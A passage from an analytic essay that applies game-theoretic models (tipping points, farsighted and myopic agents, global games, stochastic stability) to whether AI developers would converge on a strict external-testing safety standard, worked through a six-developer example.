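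These differences weaken the apparent agreement on 25%. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed the literature and found an average of about 25%, with tipping possible anywhere from 10% to 43%. Only 12 articles had usable data, including those by Centola and colleagues and by Andreoni and colleagues. The review defines the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption accelerates fastest, so the figure includes recent converts. A committed group of 10% that had already won over another 15% could be recorded as a tipping point of 25%. Some of the groups in the review never tipped.

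### Historical cases and missing failures

The lowest estimates come from historical cases of small groups that changed a language or brought down a government. Failed attempts by groups of the same size are harder to find because they may have left no records.

Suppose 1,000 groups each make up 1% of their societies and five of them succeed. A historian who finds only those five would correctly conclude that 1% can be enough, but would have no way of knowing that only 0.5% of groups that size succeeded. To estimate a critical share, researchers need to know how often groups of each size failed. Even a collection that includes failures will tend to miss groups too small to attract attention.

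Historical counts may also miss people with low thresholds, who quietly agreed with the activists and needed little persuasion. In that case, the visible group was large enough only because of these people, and the same number of activists might achieve nothing elsewhere.

This would be a problem in studying AI safety standards, because a proposal that rivals rejected in private may never become known, while a standard that spread from one company is easy to trace through published policies. Committed developers would therefore look more effective than they are.

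### Populations of language models

Researchers can now run the naming game with language models in place of people and repeat it thousands of times. The models are choosing words and, unlike companies, have no customers or costs, so the percentages from these experiments can't be applied to developers. The experiments do show how sensitive a critical share is to conditions.

In these studies, the size of the committed group needed depended on which convention was being replaced. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), overturning a name the models favoured took a larger committed minority. With one model, the population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Flint and colleagues found a case in which 3% of agents could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Moving through an intermediate convention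 sometimes required a smaller committed group than a direct change, but such routes were rare.

The network matters as well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, took an earlier study's records of how four language models choose between two words and used them to simulate 10,000 agents. On a network where a few agents had far more links than the rest, the median critical share depended on where the committed agents were:

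- 3% when they had the most links.
- 16% when their positions were random.
- 35% when they had the fewest links.

These results are similar when the committed group is measured by its share of links instead of its share of agents. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they held about 16% of all the ends of links. A random 16% of agents also held about 16%, and the least-connected 35% held about 17%. In this game, the committed agents' share of all interactions seems to predict success much better than their share of the population. The calculation is rough, because the medians combine different models and pairs of words.

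The same percentage can also have different effects in groups of different sizes. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a language model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 of 10 had shared, it agreed at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared, it agreed between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The model responded to the number of accounts as well as the fraction. They had told the model to maximise engagement, and it gained nothing from matching others, so companies may behave quite differently.

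### What is 25% of six developers?

The laboratory threshold of 25% suggests that one committed developer out of six (17%) is too few and two (33%) are enough. Among ten developers, two would be too few and three enough. But the range of 10% to 43% in the review by Everall and colleagues would put the threshold anywhere from one to three developers out of six, or from one to five out of ten, which covers most plausible answers.

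Formulas for large populations also become inaccurate at this size, because each developer responds only to its rivals. In the fully linked group of six, two committed developers are 33% of the group but 40% of every other developer's rivals, which is just enough to tip the group at a threshold of 0.4. In a group of thousands, the two shares would be almost identical.

Chance also matters more in a small group. Suppose six developers followed the rule from the naming game, with equal payoffs and one of them committed. Each of the others would meet the strict standard in 20% of its interactions, and the chance that the standard made up most of its last 12 would be only 0.4%. If one of them switched, the remaining four would each meet the strict standard in 40% of their interactions, and once their last 12 all came after the switch, the chance would be 16%. In a group of 1,000, one such switch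 would make almost no difference. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports that simulations with too few agents tip at smaller committed shares than large ones do.

The experiment by Andreoni and colleagues gives some support for this. In the basic version, with a threshold of 43%, none of the six groups of 20 changed. With the same threshold and groups of ten, three of six changed. The smaller groups also had the lowest average earnings in the experiment, because the transition took longer. A small industry may therefore be easier to change than the percentages suggest, but still go through a long and costly period of disagreement.

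Time is another obstacle to applying these results. Groups in the naming game played about 45 rounds on average. A developer that reconsidered its safety policy every three months would need more than 11 years to make as many decisions, and the companies in the group would probably have changed by then.

### Unequal developers

Counting companies is misleading if some have more influence than others. Suppose six developers have market shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, and each weights its rivals by market share. The threshold is 0.4, and the uncommitted developers start with the weak standard.

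| Committed to strict | Share of developers | Share of market | Others that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 17% | 40% | All five |
| The three smallest | 50% | 20% | None |

The largest developer has between 42% and 53% of the weight in each of its rivals' decisions, so if it adopts the standard, all of them follow. The three smallest of the six developers together have only 33% of the weight in the largest developer's decision and less in the decisions of the other two, so if only those three adopt, none of the others follow.

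Market share may not be the right measure of influence. A small company that many researchers want to join could strongly influence the companies it competes with for staff, and an evaluator might care most about whichever developer orders the most tests. The weights would then differ between parts of a standard.

### What would a better test measure?

A more relevant experiment would use groups of six to ten players who knew one another's identities and had unequal influence. The players would make a few expensive, public decisions instead of dozens of cheap, anonymous ones. Committed players would lose income until others joined them, as a company would. Researchers could vary which players were committed as well as how many.

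It would also need many more groups. Andreoni and colleagues ran six groups in each condition, enough to distinguish near-certain success from near-certain failure. But a minority that succeeded only 60% of the time would still tip all six groups in about one experiment in 20. Groups this small may have no sharp threshold, so the most useful result would be the probability of success for each number of committed players.

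Outside the laboratory, researchers could ask each developer which rivals would have to adopt external testing before it did the same, then compare the answers with what it did when those rivals adopted it. Companies have reasons to overstate how willing they are, so their behaviour would be better evidence than their answers. Researchers would also need to record each standard when it was proposed, so that their list included those that nobody else adopted.

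## What changes when some developers anticipate the others' replies?

A myopic developer rejects any standard that would lower its payoff today, even if others would soon follow its lead. This is why the cascade stops at D in the six-developer example with A committed to the strict standard. D earns 4 from the weak standard and would earn only 3 from the strict one. But if D switched, E and F would each gain by following, and D would then earn 9. A developer that foresees this has a good reason to accept the lower payoff for a while.

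*Coordination on networks with farsighted and myopic agents* (Mauleon, Schopohl and colleagues, 2022) models groups in which some members anticipate the others' replies and some don't. It covers projects in general, such as new technologies, social media platforms and joint research, so applying it to AI safety standards is an interpretation.

### Projects that need enough users

The players in the model are linked in a fixed network, and each chooses one of two projects. The paper distinguishes stubborn players, who are committed to a project, from moderate players, who care only about who else chooses each one.

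A project succeeds only if enough players choose it. This minimum counts the whole group, not just a player's neighbours, and it may differ between the two projects. Suppose n players, including the player in question, choose a project with minimum t, and m of them are that player's neighbours. The player then earns

- −c if n is less than t
- b + φ(m) if n is at least t.

Here c is the loss from backing a project that fails, b is a fixed positive benefit, and φ(m) is a further benefit that rises with the number of matching neighbours. A social media platform has this structure because it needs many users to survive but is worth more to a person whose friends are on it. Outside testing of AI models may be similar if an evaluator needs a minimum number of clients to stay in business.

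In this model, a matching neighbour is worth the same under either project. In the six-developer example, a strict match is worth 3 and a weak match is worth 2, so some of the paper's results change.

### Improving paths and stable profiles

A profile is a list of who has chosen what. An improving path leads from one profile to another through a series of switches, made by one player at a time. The two types of player have different reasons to take part:

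- A myopic player switches only if this raises its payoff at once.
- A farsighted player switches if it will earn more at the end of the path than it did just before switching, whatever it earns in between.

A profile is stable if no improving path leads away from it. Players of both types move only if they would gain by it, not if they would earn the same either way.

The path below starts with A committed to the strict standard and the others using the weak one. It uses the payoffs of the six-developer example, with no minimum number of users.

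| Developer that switches | Payoff before | Payoff just after | Payoff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 6 | 6 |

D is the only developer whose own switch lowers its payoff. If D is myopic, the path ends after C switches, and the group remains split. If D is farsighted, the path continues to the end, and "all strict" is the only stable profile. E or F could take D's place, but would lose more at first. E's payoff would fall from 4 to 0, then rise to 3 once D or F followed and to 6 once both had. Foresight in B or C makes no difference, because both would switch anyway.

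When all six developers use the weak standard, A earns 4. If it switches to the strict one, it earns 0 at first, then 3 once B follows and 6 once C does. A would therefore start the same cascade if it were farsighted rather than committed. But if B failed to respond, a farsighted A would have reason to give up the strict standard, while a committed A would keep it.

Without any committed developers, the example has four equilibria. Foresight reduces the number that are stable, depending on who has it.

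| Farsighted developers | Stable profiles |
|---|---|
| None | All strict; all weak; either triangle strict and the other weak |
| C | All strict; all weak; only A, B and C strict |
| A | All strict; only A, B and C strict |
| A and D | All strict |

C achieves less than A because it has more to lose. It earns 6 when everyone uses the weak standard and would earn the same if it led A and B to the strict one, so it has no reason to move first. Any pair with one farsighted developer in each triangle has the same effect as A and D. Two farsighted developers in the same triangle cannot bring the other triangle to the strict standard, because its members all wait for one another to adopt it.

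### What the theorems guarantee

Mauleon and colleagues prove that when all moderate players are myopic, the stable profiles are exactly the equilibria. Making a player farsighted can remove profiles from this set but never add any. Part of the reason is that an improving path can consist of a single step, so farsighted players also make any switch that benefits them immediately. A profile that isn't an equilibrium therefore can't be stable.

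The set is never empty. To show this, Mauleon and colleagues first prove that if farsighted players can get from one profile to another, they can do so with each player switching at most once. This turns the problem into a finite game. Players decide in a fixed order whether to stay or switch. Whoever switches drops out, and the remaining players decide again from the start of the order. Working backwards from the last possible decisions gives a profile that is stable when everyone is farsighted.

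If all players are farsighted and none is committed, the only stable profiles are the two in which everyone chooses the same project. In a divided group, some player has a neighbour on the other project, because the network is connected, and would match more neighbours if everyone chose that project. When that player switches, the neighbours it used to match now have a mismatched neighbour, so they have the same reason to switch. The change can spread link by link through the whole network.

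The argument works in both directions, so foresight alone leads to agreement but doesn't determine which project wins. In the six-developer example, though, foresight leads to the strict standard. A developer on the weak standard earns at most 2 per link but would earn 3 per link if everyone were strict. Every weak developer therefore gains from a path to "all strict", and no developer gains from a path away from it. The paper's result about foresight alone would be less encouraging for a standard that is no more profitable than its rival.

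Suppose two projects are equally valuable, all the committed players support the same one, and everyone else is farsighted. The whole group then chooses that project, even if there is only one committed player, and wherever in the network the committed players are. The same result holds when a developer is committed to the weak standard.

### When a standard needs four users

The calculations so far assume that a standard can benefit its users however many there are. Suppose instead that the strict standard fails unless at least four of the six developers use it. To fit the paper's rule, let b and c both be 1, and keep the values of 3 and 2 for matched links. A is committed to the strict standard, and the others start with the weak one.

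B no longer follows A, because it would lose 1 as one of only two users, whereas it earns 3 from the weak standard. C would not follow as the third user either. Whether B and C's foresight is enough to bring in everyone else depends on what happens to the weak standard when it loses users.

If the weak standard also needs four users, farsighted developers B and C can make it fail by switching to the strict one. B switches first and its payoff falls from 3 to −1, and C then does the same. Each standard now has three users, so both fail and all six developers have a payoff of −1. D then becomes the fourth strict user, which immediately raises its payoff from −1 to 4. E and F also switch out of self-interest. B ends with a payoff of 7 and C with 10.

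But the weak standard may not need a minimum number of users, because a developer can publish its own test report even if nobody else does. In that case, after B and C switch, D earns 5 by staying on the weak standard with E and F, but would earn 4 as the fourth user of the strict one. D therefore doesn't switch and the strict standard fails, so B and C, anticipating this, have no reason to switch in the first place.

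A different pair can succeed. If B and D are farsighted and both switch, all of C's neighbours are strict, so C raises its payoff from 1 to 10 by becoming the fourth user, and E and F follow. Any two farsighted developers among the five are enough, except B and C. A switch by B and C leaves the triangle D, E and F intact, whereas every other pair gives some myopic developer enough strict neighbours to switch. One farsighted developer is not enough under either version of the rule, since the strict standard would still have only two users.

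A farsighted developer's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do. B should switch first only if it expects another developer to accept a loss after it, and C might prefer to let D take that loss. The definition of an improving path doesn't address this problem, because it requires only that a suitable path exist. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, criticise a closely related concept for the same reason. It can give unreasonable predictions because the players along a chain of moves need not be making their best moves or expecting the same continuation.

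### Committed developers on both sides

Foresight does not always produce agreement when each standard has committed supporters. Taalaibekova's *Diffusion of Opinions and Innovations among Limitedly Forward-looking Individuals* gives an example with seven players, two of whom are committed, one to each project. When the other five are myopic, six profiles are stable.

One player in this example has two neighbours, one of whom is committed to the second project. In two of the stable profiles, this player matches only its uncommitted neighbour. If it switched, it would match only the committed one, so its payoff would not change at first. But two of the uncommitted neighbour's three neighbours would then be on the second project, so that neighbour would switch too, and the player would match both neighbours. A farsighted player anticipates this and switches, so these two profiles are no longer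 stable. The other four profiles remain stable even when all five uncommitted players are farsighted, and some of these profiles still divide the group.

The six-developer network can end up divided for a similar reason. Suppose every matched link pays 1 under either standard, as in the paper's model, and neither standard needs a minimum number of users. A is committed to the strict standard and F to the weak one. With myopic players there are three equilibria:

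- Everyone except F is strict.
- Everyone except A is weak.
- A, B and C are strict, while D, E and F are weak.

If B and E are farsighted, only the third equilibrium is stable. When everyone except F is strict, E matches D but not F. If E switches to the weak standard, it matches F instead. D then switches too, because two of its three neighbours are now weak, and E matches both. B can undo the second equilibrium in the same way.

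Foresight makes the developers better off, since six of the seven links now match instead of five. But it also leaves the group evenly split, while the other two equilibria each had five developers on one standard. Mauleon and colleagues note that the two aims can conflict when both projects have committed supporters, because different parts of the network may gain by agreeing locally on different projects.

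With the original payoffs of 3 and 2, the same network has no stable profile if D and E are both farsighted. When everyone except F is strict, D earns 6 and E earns 3. When the triangles are split, D and E each earn 4. E prefers the split and can cause it by moving to the weak standard, because D would follow. D then prefers to return to the strict standard and can cause that too, because E would follow. So the paper's guarantee of a stable profile does not extend to standards of different value. In practice, D and E might keep revising their policies, or they might negotiate.

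The position of the committed developers also matters. If every route between two developers passes through a committed one, and both projects can succeed with a single user, the two developers' choices do not affect each other. For example, if C is committed to the weak standard, neither A nor B can influence D, however far ahead any of them looks. Mauleon and colleagues also show that when everyone is farsighted, all the moderate developers choose the same project if each has more neighbours committed to that project than to the other.

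### Adding links or adding foresight

Mauleon and colleagues consider a planner who wants as many players as possible to choose the same project. The planner can add links or turn myopic players into farsighted ones. On some networks, the two measures are substitutes.

Their main example is a ring, in which each player has two neighbours and either project can succeed with one user. Suppose three neighbouring players have chosen one project and everyone else has chosen the other. If two of the three become farsighted, the whole block will switch. The planner could instead link the player at each end of the block to one more player outside it. Each end player would then have two neighbours outside the block and one inside, so both would switch, and the middle player would follow. In general, getting a block of x players to switch takes x − 1 new links, x − 1 farsighted players or a mix of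 the two totalling x − 1.

This stops working if one player in the block is committed. A farsighted neighbour of that player gains nothing from leaving, because it would gain a match with its neighbour outside the block but permanently lose its match with the committed player. The planner has to add links to players outside the block first, so that the neighbour has enough to gain by leaving. Mauleon and colleagues similarly suggest that, when two communities each contain strong partisans, contacts between them should be created before people are taught to look ahead.

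Other networks need less help:

- On a line, agreement is certain when nobody is committed and at most one player is myopic.
- In a fully linked network, the moderate players agree in every stable profile, although they may agree on either project.
- In a star, where one central player has links to all the others and they have no other links, the central player's type matters most. If it is myopic, the moderate players may agree on either project. If it is farsighted, they all choose the project with more committed supporters, provided that these and the farsighted players together reach the project's minimum.

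The result for the star also requires that each project needs fewer than half the players to succeed.

Links and foresight can also substitute for each other in the six-developer example when A is committed and the original payoffs apply. Adding the link AD brings in all six developers, and so does making D farsighted. The two measures can also work together. On its own, the link BD stops B from following A. But if B is also farsighted, it gives up a payoff of 4 for one of 3, and C follows. Because of the link BD, D then has two strict neighbours out of four and switches, followed by E and F.

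The planner in the paper aims for agreement, regardless of which project the group chooses. A regulator that wants the strict standard would have to check which way the group would move before making its members better connected or more farsighted.

### How far ahead do people look?

Mauleon and colleagues cite an experiment as their reason for mixing the two types. For *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (2016), Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues recruited 288 students in Milan and split them into 72 groups of four. The groups decided which links to form, rather than which project to choose. Every group started without links, and in each stage a computer picked a pair at random. Both members had to agree to form a link, but either could break an existing one. Players knew what every possible network would pay, and only the final network counted towards their earnings.

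The researchers chose the payoffs so that a myopic group would never form a link, while a farsighted group would build a particular, more profitable network. They ran three versions of the game, and each group played its version three times. In the last round of two versions, around 70% of groups ended in the farsighted network and fewer than 20% had no links. In the third version, only about 20% ended in the farsighted network, and half of all games ended with no links.

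The third version differed because a player in the farsighted network could reach a better position by breaking one link and waiting for another to form. Perfectly farsighted players would anticipate the replies that make this move pointless in the long run, but the students mostly did not. Groups in this version reached a farsighted network 42 times and left it 32 times.

These results fall between perfect myopia and perfect foresight. In the middle of the game, immediate gain could explain about 60% of the moves that changed the network. Allowing for paths of two moves explained about 15 percentage points more, and paths of three moves added another 10. Longer paths added very little.

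Kirchsteiger and colleagues classified 211 of the students as myopic and 77 as looking up to three moves ahead. These labels are rough, because the rules failed to match 37% of the students' choices. The farsighted share also varied between 26% and 40% across the versions, which suggests that foresight depends on the situation as well as the person. Kirchsteiger and colleagues advise against dividing people strictly into types. Their evidence supports a mixture of short and slightly longer horizons better than it supports the fully farsighted players of the 2022 model.

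### How much foresight the first move requires

Foresight limited to about three moves would be enough in some versions of the six-developer example but not in others. The next table gives the number of moves, including its own, that the first farsighted developer must foresee to reach a point where it earns more than it did at the start. The payoffs are again 3 and 2, with no minimum number of users. The last column shows how confident the developer must be that everyone who could follow will do so, assuming that otherwise nobody follows and it cannot go back.

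| Network | Committed | First to accept a loss | Payoff before and after | Moves to foresee | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | A | D | 4, then 3 | 2 | 17% |
| Two triangles | None | A | 4, then 0 | 3 | 67% |
| Fully linked | A | B | 8, then 3 | 3 | 42% |
| Fully linked | None | Any | 10, then 0 | 5 | 67% |

D has the easiest decision because it earns 6 as soon as E or F follows, more than the 4 it gave up. In the fully linked group without a committed developer, the first developer to switch must expect four others to join before it comes out ahead. Few of the students seemed to plan that far ahead. If A is committed, the first farsighted developer needs to foresee only three moves, so a commitment can make up for limited foresight.

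The fully linked group also needs more farsighted developers. With A committed, B's switch leaves each of the others earning 6 under either standard. Under the paper's definition, a myopic developer switches only for a definite gain, so a second farsighted developer must switch before the myopic ones follow. Without A's commitment, three developers must be farsighted.

The experiment in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game* (Masiliūnas, 2017) comes closer to the choice of a standard. Players were in groups of six, with no network. In each of 33 rounds, they chose between a safe action that paid 60 and a risky one that paid 100 if enough members chose it and 5 if not. The number required was high at first, and all groups settled on the safe action. Masiliūnas then lowered that number to see whether the groups would switch to the risky one. Players learned what another member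 had done only if that member paid to disclose it.

Half of the groups moved to the better outcome when disclosure was cheap, and none did when it was expensive. The groups that moved stayed there even after the minimum rose again. Masiliūnas also measured foresight with a separate task. In the cheap condition, more farsighted players more often left the safe action and disclosed that they had, while willingness to take risks and concern for others had no significant effect. The model would predict this, since a player who accepts a loss to influence others gains nothing if they don't see it. Similarly, a developer that adopted outside testing quietly would be poorly placed to lead others to do the same.

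### From students to AI companies

None of this measures how far ahead companies look. *R&D network formation with myopic and farsighted firms* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2023) applies the same distinction to companies that form research partnerships, but it is theoretical. Companies have reasons to plan further ahead than students playing for an average of about €16. They employ people to anticipate competitors, have months to consider a change of policy, and have far more money at stake.

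Developers also face a harder problem than the students in Milan, who could look up the payoff of every network. Kirchsteiger and colleagues point out that perfect foresight becomes more demanding as a network grows, because a player has to know the whole network, and they think their small groups gave it the best chance of appearing. Looking two or three moves ahead requires only local knowledge, so they see no reason why their finding that players do this should fail in larger networks. Having few frontier developers makes foresight easier, but each knows little about what a stricter standard would cost its rivals.

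D's decision depends on such knowledge. It switches because it believes that E would earn 3 by following and 2 by staying. If E had a private benefit of more than 1 from the weak standard, perhaps because its customers expect fast releases, it would stay. F would be in the same position, and if it had a similar benefit, D would have given up a payoff of 4 for one of 3 and gained nothing in return. A farsighted developer may therefore want to find out how its neighbours would respond, or get a conditional promise from one of them, before it switches.

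## Why might developers who look ahead still settle on the worse standard?

Foresight favours the strict standard in the six-developer example because every developer earns more when all of them are strict. This can still be true if each developer that uses the strict standard pays a running cost of k per period, perhaps in evaluators' fees, and payoffs are otherwise unchanged. With k at 1.5, A earns 4.5 when everyone is strict and 4 when everyone is weak, while C earns 7.5 when everyone is strict and 6 when everyone is weak. If all six were farsighted in Mauleon and colleagues' sense, "all strict" would be the only stable profile.

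But that result assumes that developers know one another's payoffs, switch instantly, can revise their choices and never make mistakes. If any of these assumptions fails, a group can end up with the weak standard even though every member would be better off if all adopted the strict one.

### When nobody wants to comply first

A developer that decides to adopt outside testing has to hire evaluators and give them secure access to its models, and it can't know exactly when it will be ready. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, study firms that simultaneously choose target dates for complying with a new standard. Each firm complies on its target date plus a random delay, then loses c per period until every other firm has complied, and gains d per period after that. A firm that decides not to comply gets zero.

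A firm's support ratio is c/(c + d). To see why this matters, suppose a firm will be the last to comply with probability q, and consider what happens if it moves its target slightly earlier. If it is last, the standard starts paying sooner and it gains d for each unit of time. If it isn't last, it only waits longer for the others and loses c. The two effects balance when

q × d = (1 − q) × c, which gives q = c/(c + d).

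A firm therefore wants to postpone whenever its chance of being last is below its support ratio. Since only one firm can be last, these chances add up to 1. If the support ratios add up to more than 1, at least one firm always wants a later date, and no set of dates is stable.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that if the sum of the firms' support ratios is below 1 and the firms are patient enough, the game has one equilibrium in which all firms comply and one in which none do. If the sum is 1 or more, only the equilibrium with no compliance exists, however patient the firms are. For example, if waiting costs 1 and the complete standard is worth 4, each firm's support ratio is 0.2. Four such firms can adopt the standard, but five or more can't, although each would gain 4 per period from it.

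This condition doesn't depend on the size of the random delay. Without any delay, firms could settle on any common date, and each would keep to it if the others did. When the sum is 1 or more, even a tiny uncertainty removes all these equilibria. Ostrovsky and Schwarz also let firms pay to make their dates more reliable, which doesn't change the condition unless firms can remove the uncertainty completely.

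This version makes the harsh assumption that nobody benefits until everyone has complied. Ostrovsky and Schwarz find that when firms are identical and benefits grow gradually, patient firms can adopt a standard if its net benefit is positive on average across all positions, from first adopter to last.

Suppose all six developers in the example were linked to one another. Compared with staying weak, the first to adopt the strict standard would lose 10 per period, the second would lose 5, and the third would break even. The last three would gain 5, 10 and 15. The average is a gain of 2.5, so the strict standard remains workable as long as k is below 2.5. With the stag-hunt payoffs, in which a weak developer also earns 2 from each link to a strict one, the average is a loss of 2.5, and the strict standard fails even when k is zero.

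Farrell and Saloner (1985) had reached a more hopeful conclusion from an earlier model, in which firms that decide one after another all change to a new standard if all of them would benefit. Ostrovsky and Schwarz show that this is approximately right when firms can comply quickly and see when others have done so, because one firm can then go first and the rest will soon respond. When compliance takes a long time, firms have to start before they can see what the others have done, and the support ratios matter again.

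Outside testing is probably closer to the slow case. A developer can publish a testing policy in a day, but its rivals may wait months to learn whether outsiders have really tested a model. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that it helps if firms can observe the intermediate steps.

### When each developer decides only once

Martin, Schoenebeck and Wellman (2013), in *Characterizing Strategic Cascades on Networks*, study agents who choose one at a time and can't change their choice. In terms of safety standards, each agent privately prefers the strict standard with probability p, which is below 50%. It earns π for choosing the standard it prefers, plus 1 for each neighbour that makes the same choice. A scheduler decides the order of moves and tries to get as many strict choices as possible.

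A myopic agent considers only the neighbours that have already chosen, while a strategic agent also works out how later agents are likely to respond, reasoning backwards from the last one.

In their first example, three agents are all linked to one another, p is 9% and π is 1.1. Strategic agents reason as follows:

- The third agent copies the first two if they agree, and otherwise follows its own preference.
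- The second agent, if it prefers weak, chooses weak even when the first was strict. The third will probably side with it, so it expects 2.01 from weak and 2 from strict. If it prefers strict, it still gives way when the first was weak.
- The first agent therefore chooses weak whatever it prefers. Even if it prefers strict, it expects 1.36 from strict and 2 from weak.

All three forward-looking agents end up choosing the weak standard, even in the unlikely case that they all prefer the strict one. Myopic agents do slightly better, with about 6.8% choosing the strict standard on average.

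But foresight doesn't always reduce adoption. If p were 20% in a large, fully linked group, strategic agents would start a strict cascade 20% of the time and myopic agents only about 6% of the time, because a single strict choice brings in strategic agents, while myopic ones need a lead of two strict choices.

Martin and colleagues construct one kind of network in which foresight reduces adoption from nearly 100% to zero, and another in which it raises adoption from nearly zero to 100%. Their proof that strategic agents never do better than myopic ones under the best schedule applies only to star networks.

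The increase to 100% requires a scheduler that changes the order in response to earlier choices. Such a scheduler can discourage the first agent from choosing weak, because it would respond with an order that leaves that agent with fewer matching neighbours. If the order is fixed in advance, the expected share of strict choices can't exceed p on any network, for either type of agent.

These results differ from those on farsighted stability partly because of what agents know. D was willing to accept a temporary loss because it knew that E and F would gain by following. An agent in the cascade model doesn't know what later agents prefer, and expects most of them to prefer the weak standard. It also can't win over anyone who has already chosen. Farsighted stability requires only that some favourable sequence of moves exists, while a strategic agent responds to the moves it expects. Safety standards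 fall between these two cases, since a company can rewrite its policy but can't easily take back a model it has released.

*The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) also shows that looking further ahead doesn't necessarily produce better outcomes. In one example, a traveller takes a needlessly long route because a second traveller, who is indifferent between two replies, happens to respond to it more favourably. In games where players want to match their neighbours, full foresight can lead to an outcome that a player would want to leave. A consistent rule for breaking ties prevents this.

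### Doubt about what a rival believes

Developers may also fail to coordinate because each is unsure what the other thinks. An example is a pair of linked developers with the usual payoffs and a cost k for using the strict standard.

| Own standard | Rival strict | Rival weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 − k | −k |
| Weak | 0 | 2 |

If both developers know k exactly, "both strict" and "both weak" are equilibria for any k between −2 and 3. When k is below 1, they earn more if both are strict than if both are weak.

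Now suppose each developer has only a private estimate of k, with a small error. Economists call this a global game. A developer whose estimate is well above 3 chooses the weak standard even if it is certain its rival will be strict. A developer whose estimate is about 3 knows its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects the rival to be weak at least half the time. At even odds, the strict standard is worth 1.5 − k and the weak one 1, so this developer chooses weak too.

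A developer with a slightly lower estimate can predict this, and it chooses weak for the same reason. The argument continues downwards until k reaches 0.5, where the two standards are worth the same if the rival is equally likely to choose either. If k is below −2, perhaps because customers pay extra for tested models, a developer chooses strict whatever its rival does, and a similar argument works upwards from there to 0.5.

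Only one outcome is then left for each value of k, with both developers strict if k is below 0.5 and weak if it is above. When k is 0.8, each would earn 2.2 if both were strict and 2 if both were weak. Both can be almost certain of these payoffs and still choose weak, because neither can rely on the other to risk being strict.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, prove that in general, when a game has two players and two actions, the players make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the risk-dominant choice in a symmetric game is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

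Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show that with more players, a single outcome still survives when each player gains more from an action as others move towards it, but which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. The boundary of 0.5 therefore may not hold for six unequal developers.

A more serious objection is that developers also have public information. *Common belief foundations of global games* points out that markets and other interactions often produce information that everyone can see and use to coordinate. If that information is accurate enough, either outcome can still occur. An evaluator might therefore reduce developers' doubts about one another more by publishing its prices than by telling each developer the same prices privately.

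Sharing information only with nearby developers may not be enough to avoid the worse standard. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) study infinite networks in which a risky action pays only if conditions are favourable and all of a player's neighbours take it too. Each player has a private signal about the conditions and sees the signals of everyone within a certain distance. As this distance grows, everyone becomes almost certain whether conditions are favourable.

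On a line, players can nevertheless all keep to the safe action, however far they can see, if the confidence they need to take the risk is greater than the accuracy of a single signal. Each neighbour sees one signal that the player doesn't. That signal could be unfavourable, and the resulting doubt passes along the line. On a two-dimensional grid, a neighbour sees many signals that the player doesn't. Their average is easier to predict than any one of them, so players can coordinate.

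Six developers could avoid this problem more easily. In the two-triangle network, no two developers are more than three links apart, so sharing their estimates over that distance would give all six the same information.

In *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison and Jara-Moroni consider the experimental support for global-games predictions strong, citing studies by Heinemann and colleagues (2009) and Elbittar and colleagues (2014).

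### Occasional errors over a long time

If developers sometimes choose the wrong standard by mistake, no outcome lasts forever. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) studied players who usually choose the best reply to what others are doing but occasionally choose at random. The long-run outcome depends on how many errors it takes to move the group from each standard to the other.

In a large, fully linked group with a threshold of 0.4, the strict standard can take over if 40% of developers adopt it by mistake at about the same time. The weak standard can take over only if 60% make the opposite mistake, which is much less likely. When errors are rare, the group therefore spends almost all its time on the strict standard. With the stag-hunt payoffs, the threshold is 2/3, so the weak standard has the advantage instead.

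Blume (1993) studied a version in which costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. A developer that would gain g by choosing strict rather than weak chooses strict with probability

e^(g/η)/(1 + e^(g/η)),

where η measures how noisy its decisions are. To find out where the group spends its time, each profile is given a number called its potential, which changes by exactly the gain of any developer that switches. In the six-developer example, the potential is 3 for each link between two strict developers, plus 2 for each link between two weak ones, minus k for each strict developer. The long-run frequency of a profile is proportional to e^(potential/η), so as η approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time at the profile with the highest potential.

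- "All strict" has a potential of 21 − 6k.
- "All weak" has a potential of 14.
- One strict and one weak triangle have a potential of 15 − 3k, which is never the highest.

"All strict" therefore wins if 21 − 6k is more than 14, or equivalently if k is below 7/6. This condition is much tighter than the others it might have to meet.

| "All strict" | Requires |
|---|---|
| Is an equilibrium | k up to 6 |
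| Gives the developers more in total than "all weak" | k below 14/6, or about 2.33 |
| Is selected in the long run | k below 7/6, or about 1.17 |

The second limit is the value of k at which the total payoffs, 42 − 6k and 28, are equal. It is twice the third limit because both ends of a link benefit from a match, but a developer deciding whether to switch counts only its own benefit. When k is 1.5, farsighted developers would all adopt the strict standard and each would be better off, while myopic developers that occasionally make errors would spend most of their time on the weak one.

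If all six developers were linked to one another, the limit for long-run selection would be 2.5, the same as in the model of uncertain compliance dates. Both models add up what each successive adopter gains or loses as the number of strict developers rises from zero to six.

The outcome also depends on how developers make decisions. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, reviews models in which players imitate whoever is most successful. In some of these, players settle on the efficient choice even when it isn't risk-dominant. In Guo's own model, players learn from past payoffs. If they are very inaccurate or forgetful, they all end up favouring the risk-dominant choice, even if they all started by favouring the efficient one. Their starting point can still matter if they are accurate or have long memories.

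### A benchmark that can last but is not selected

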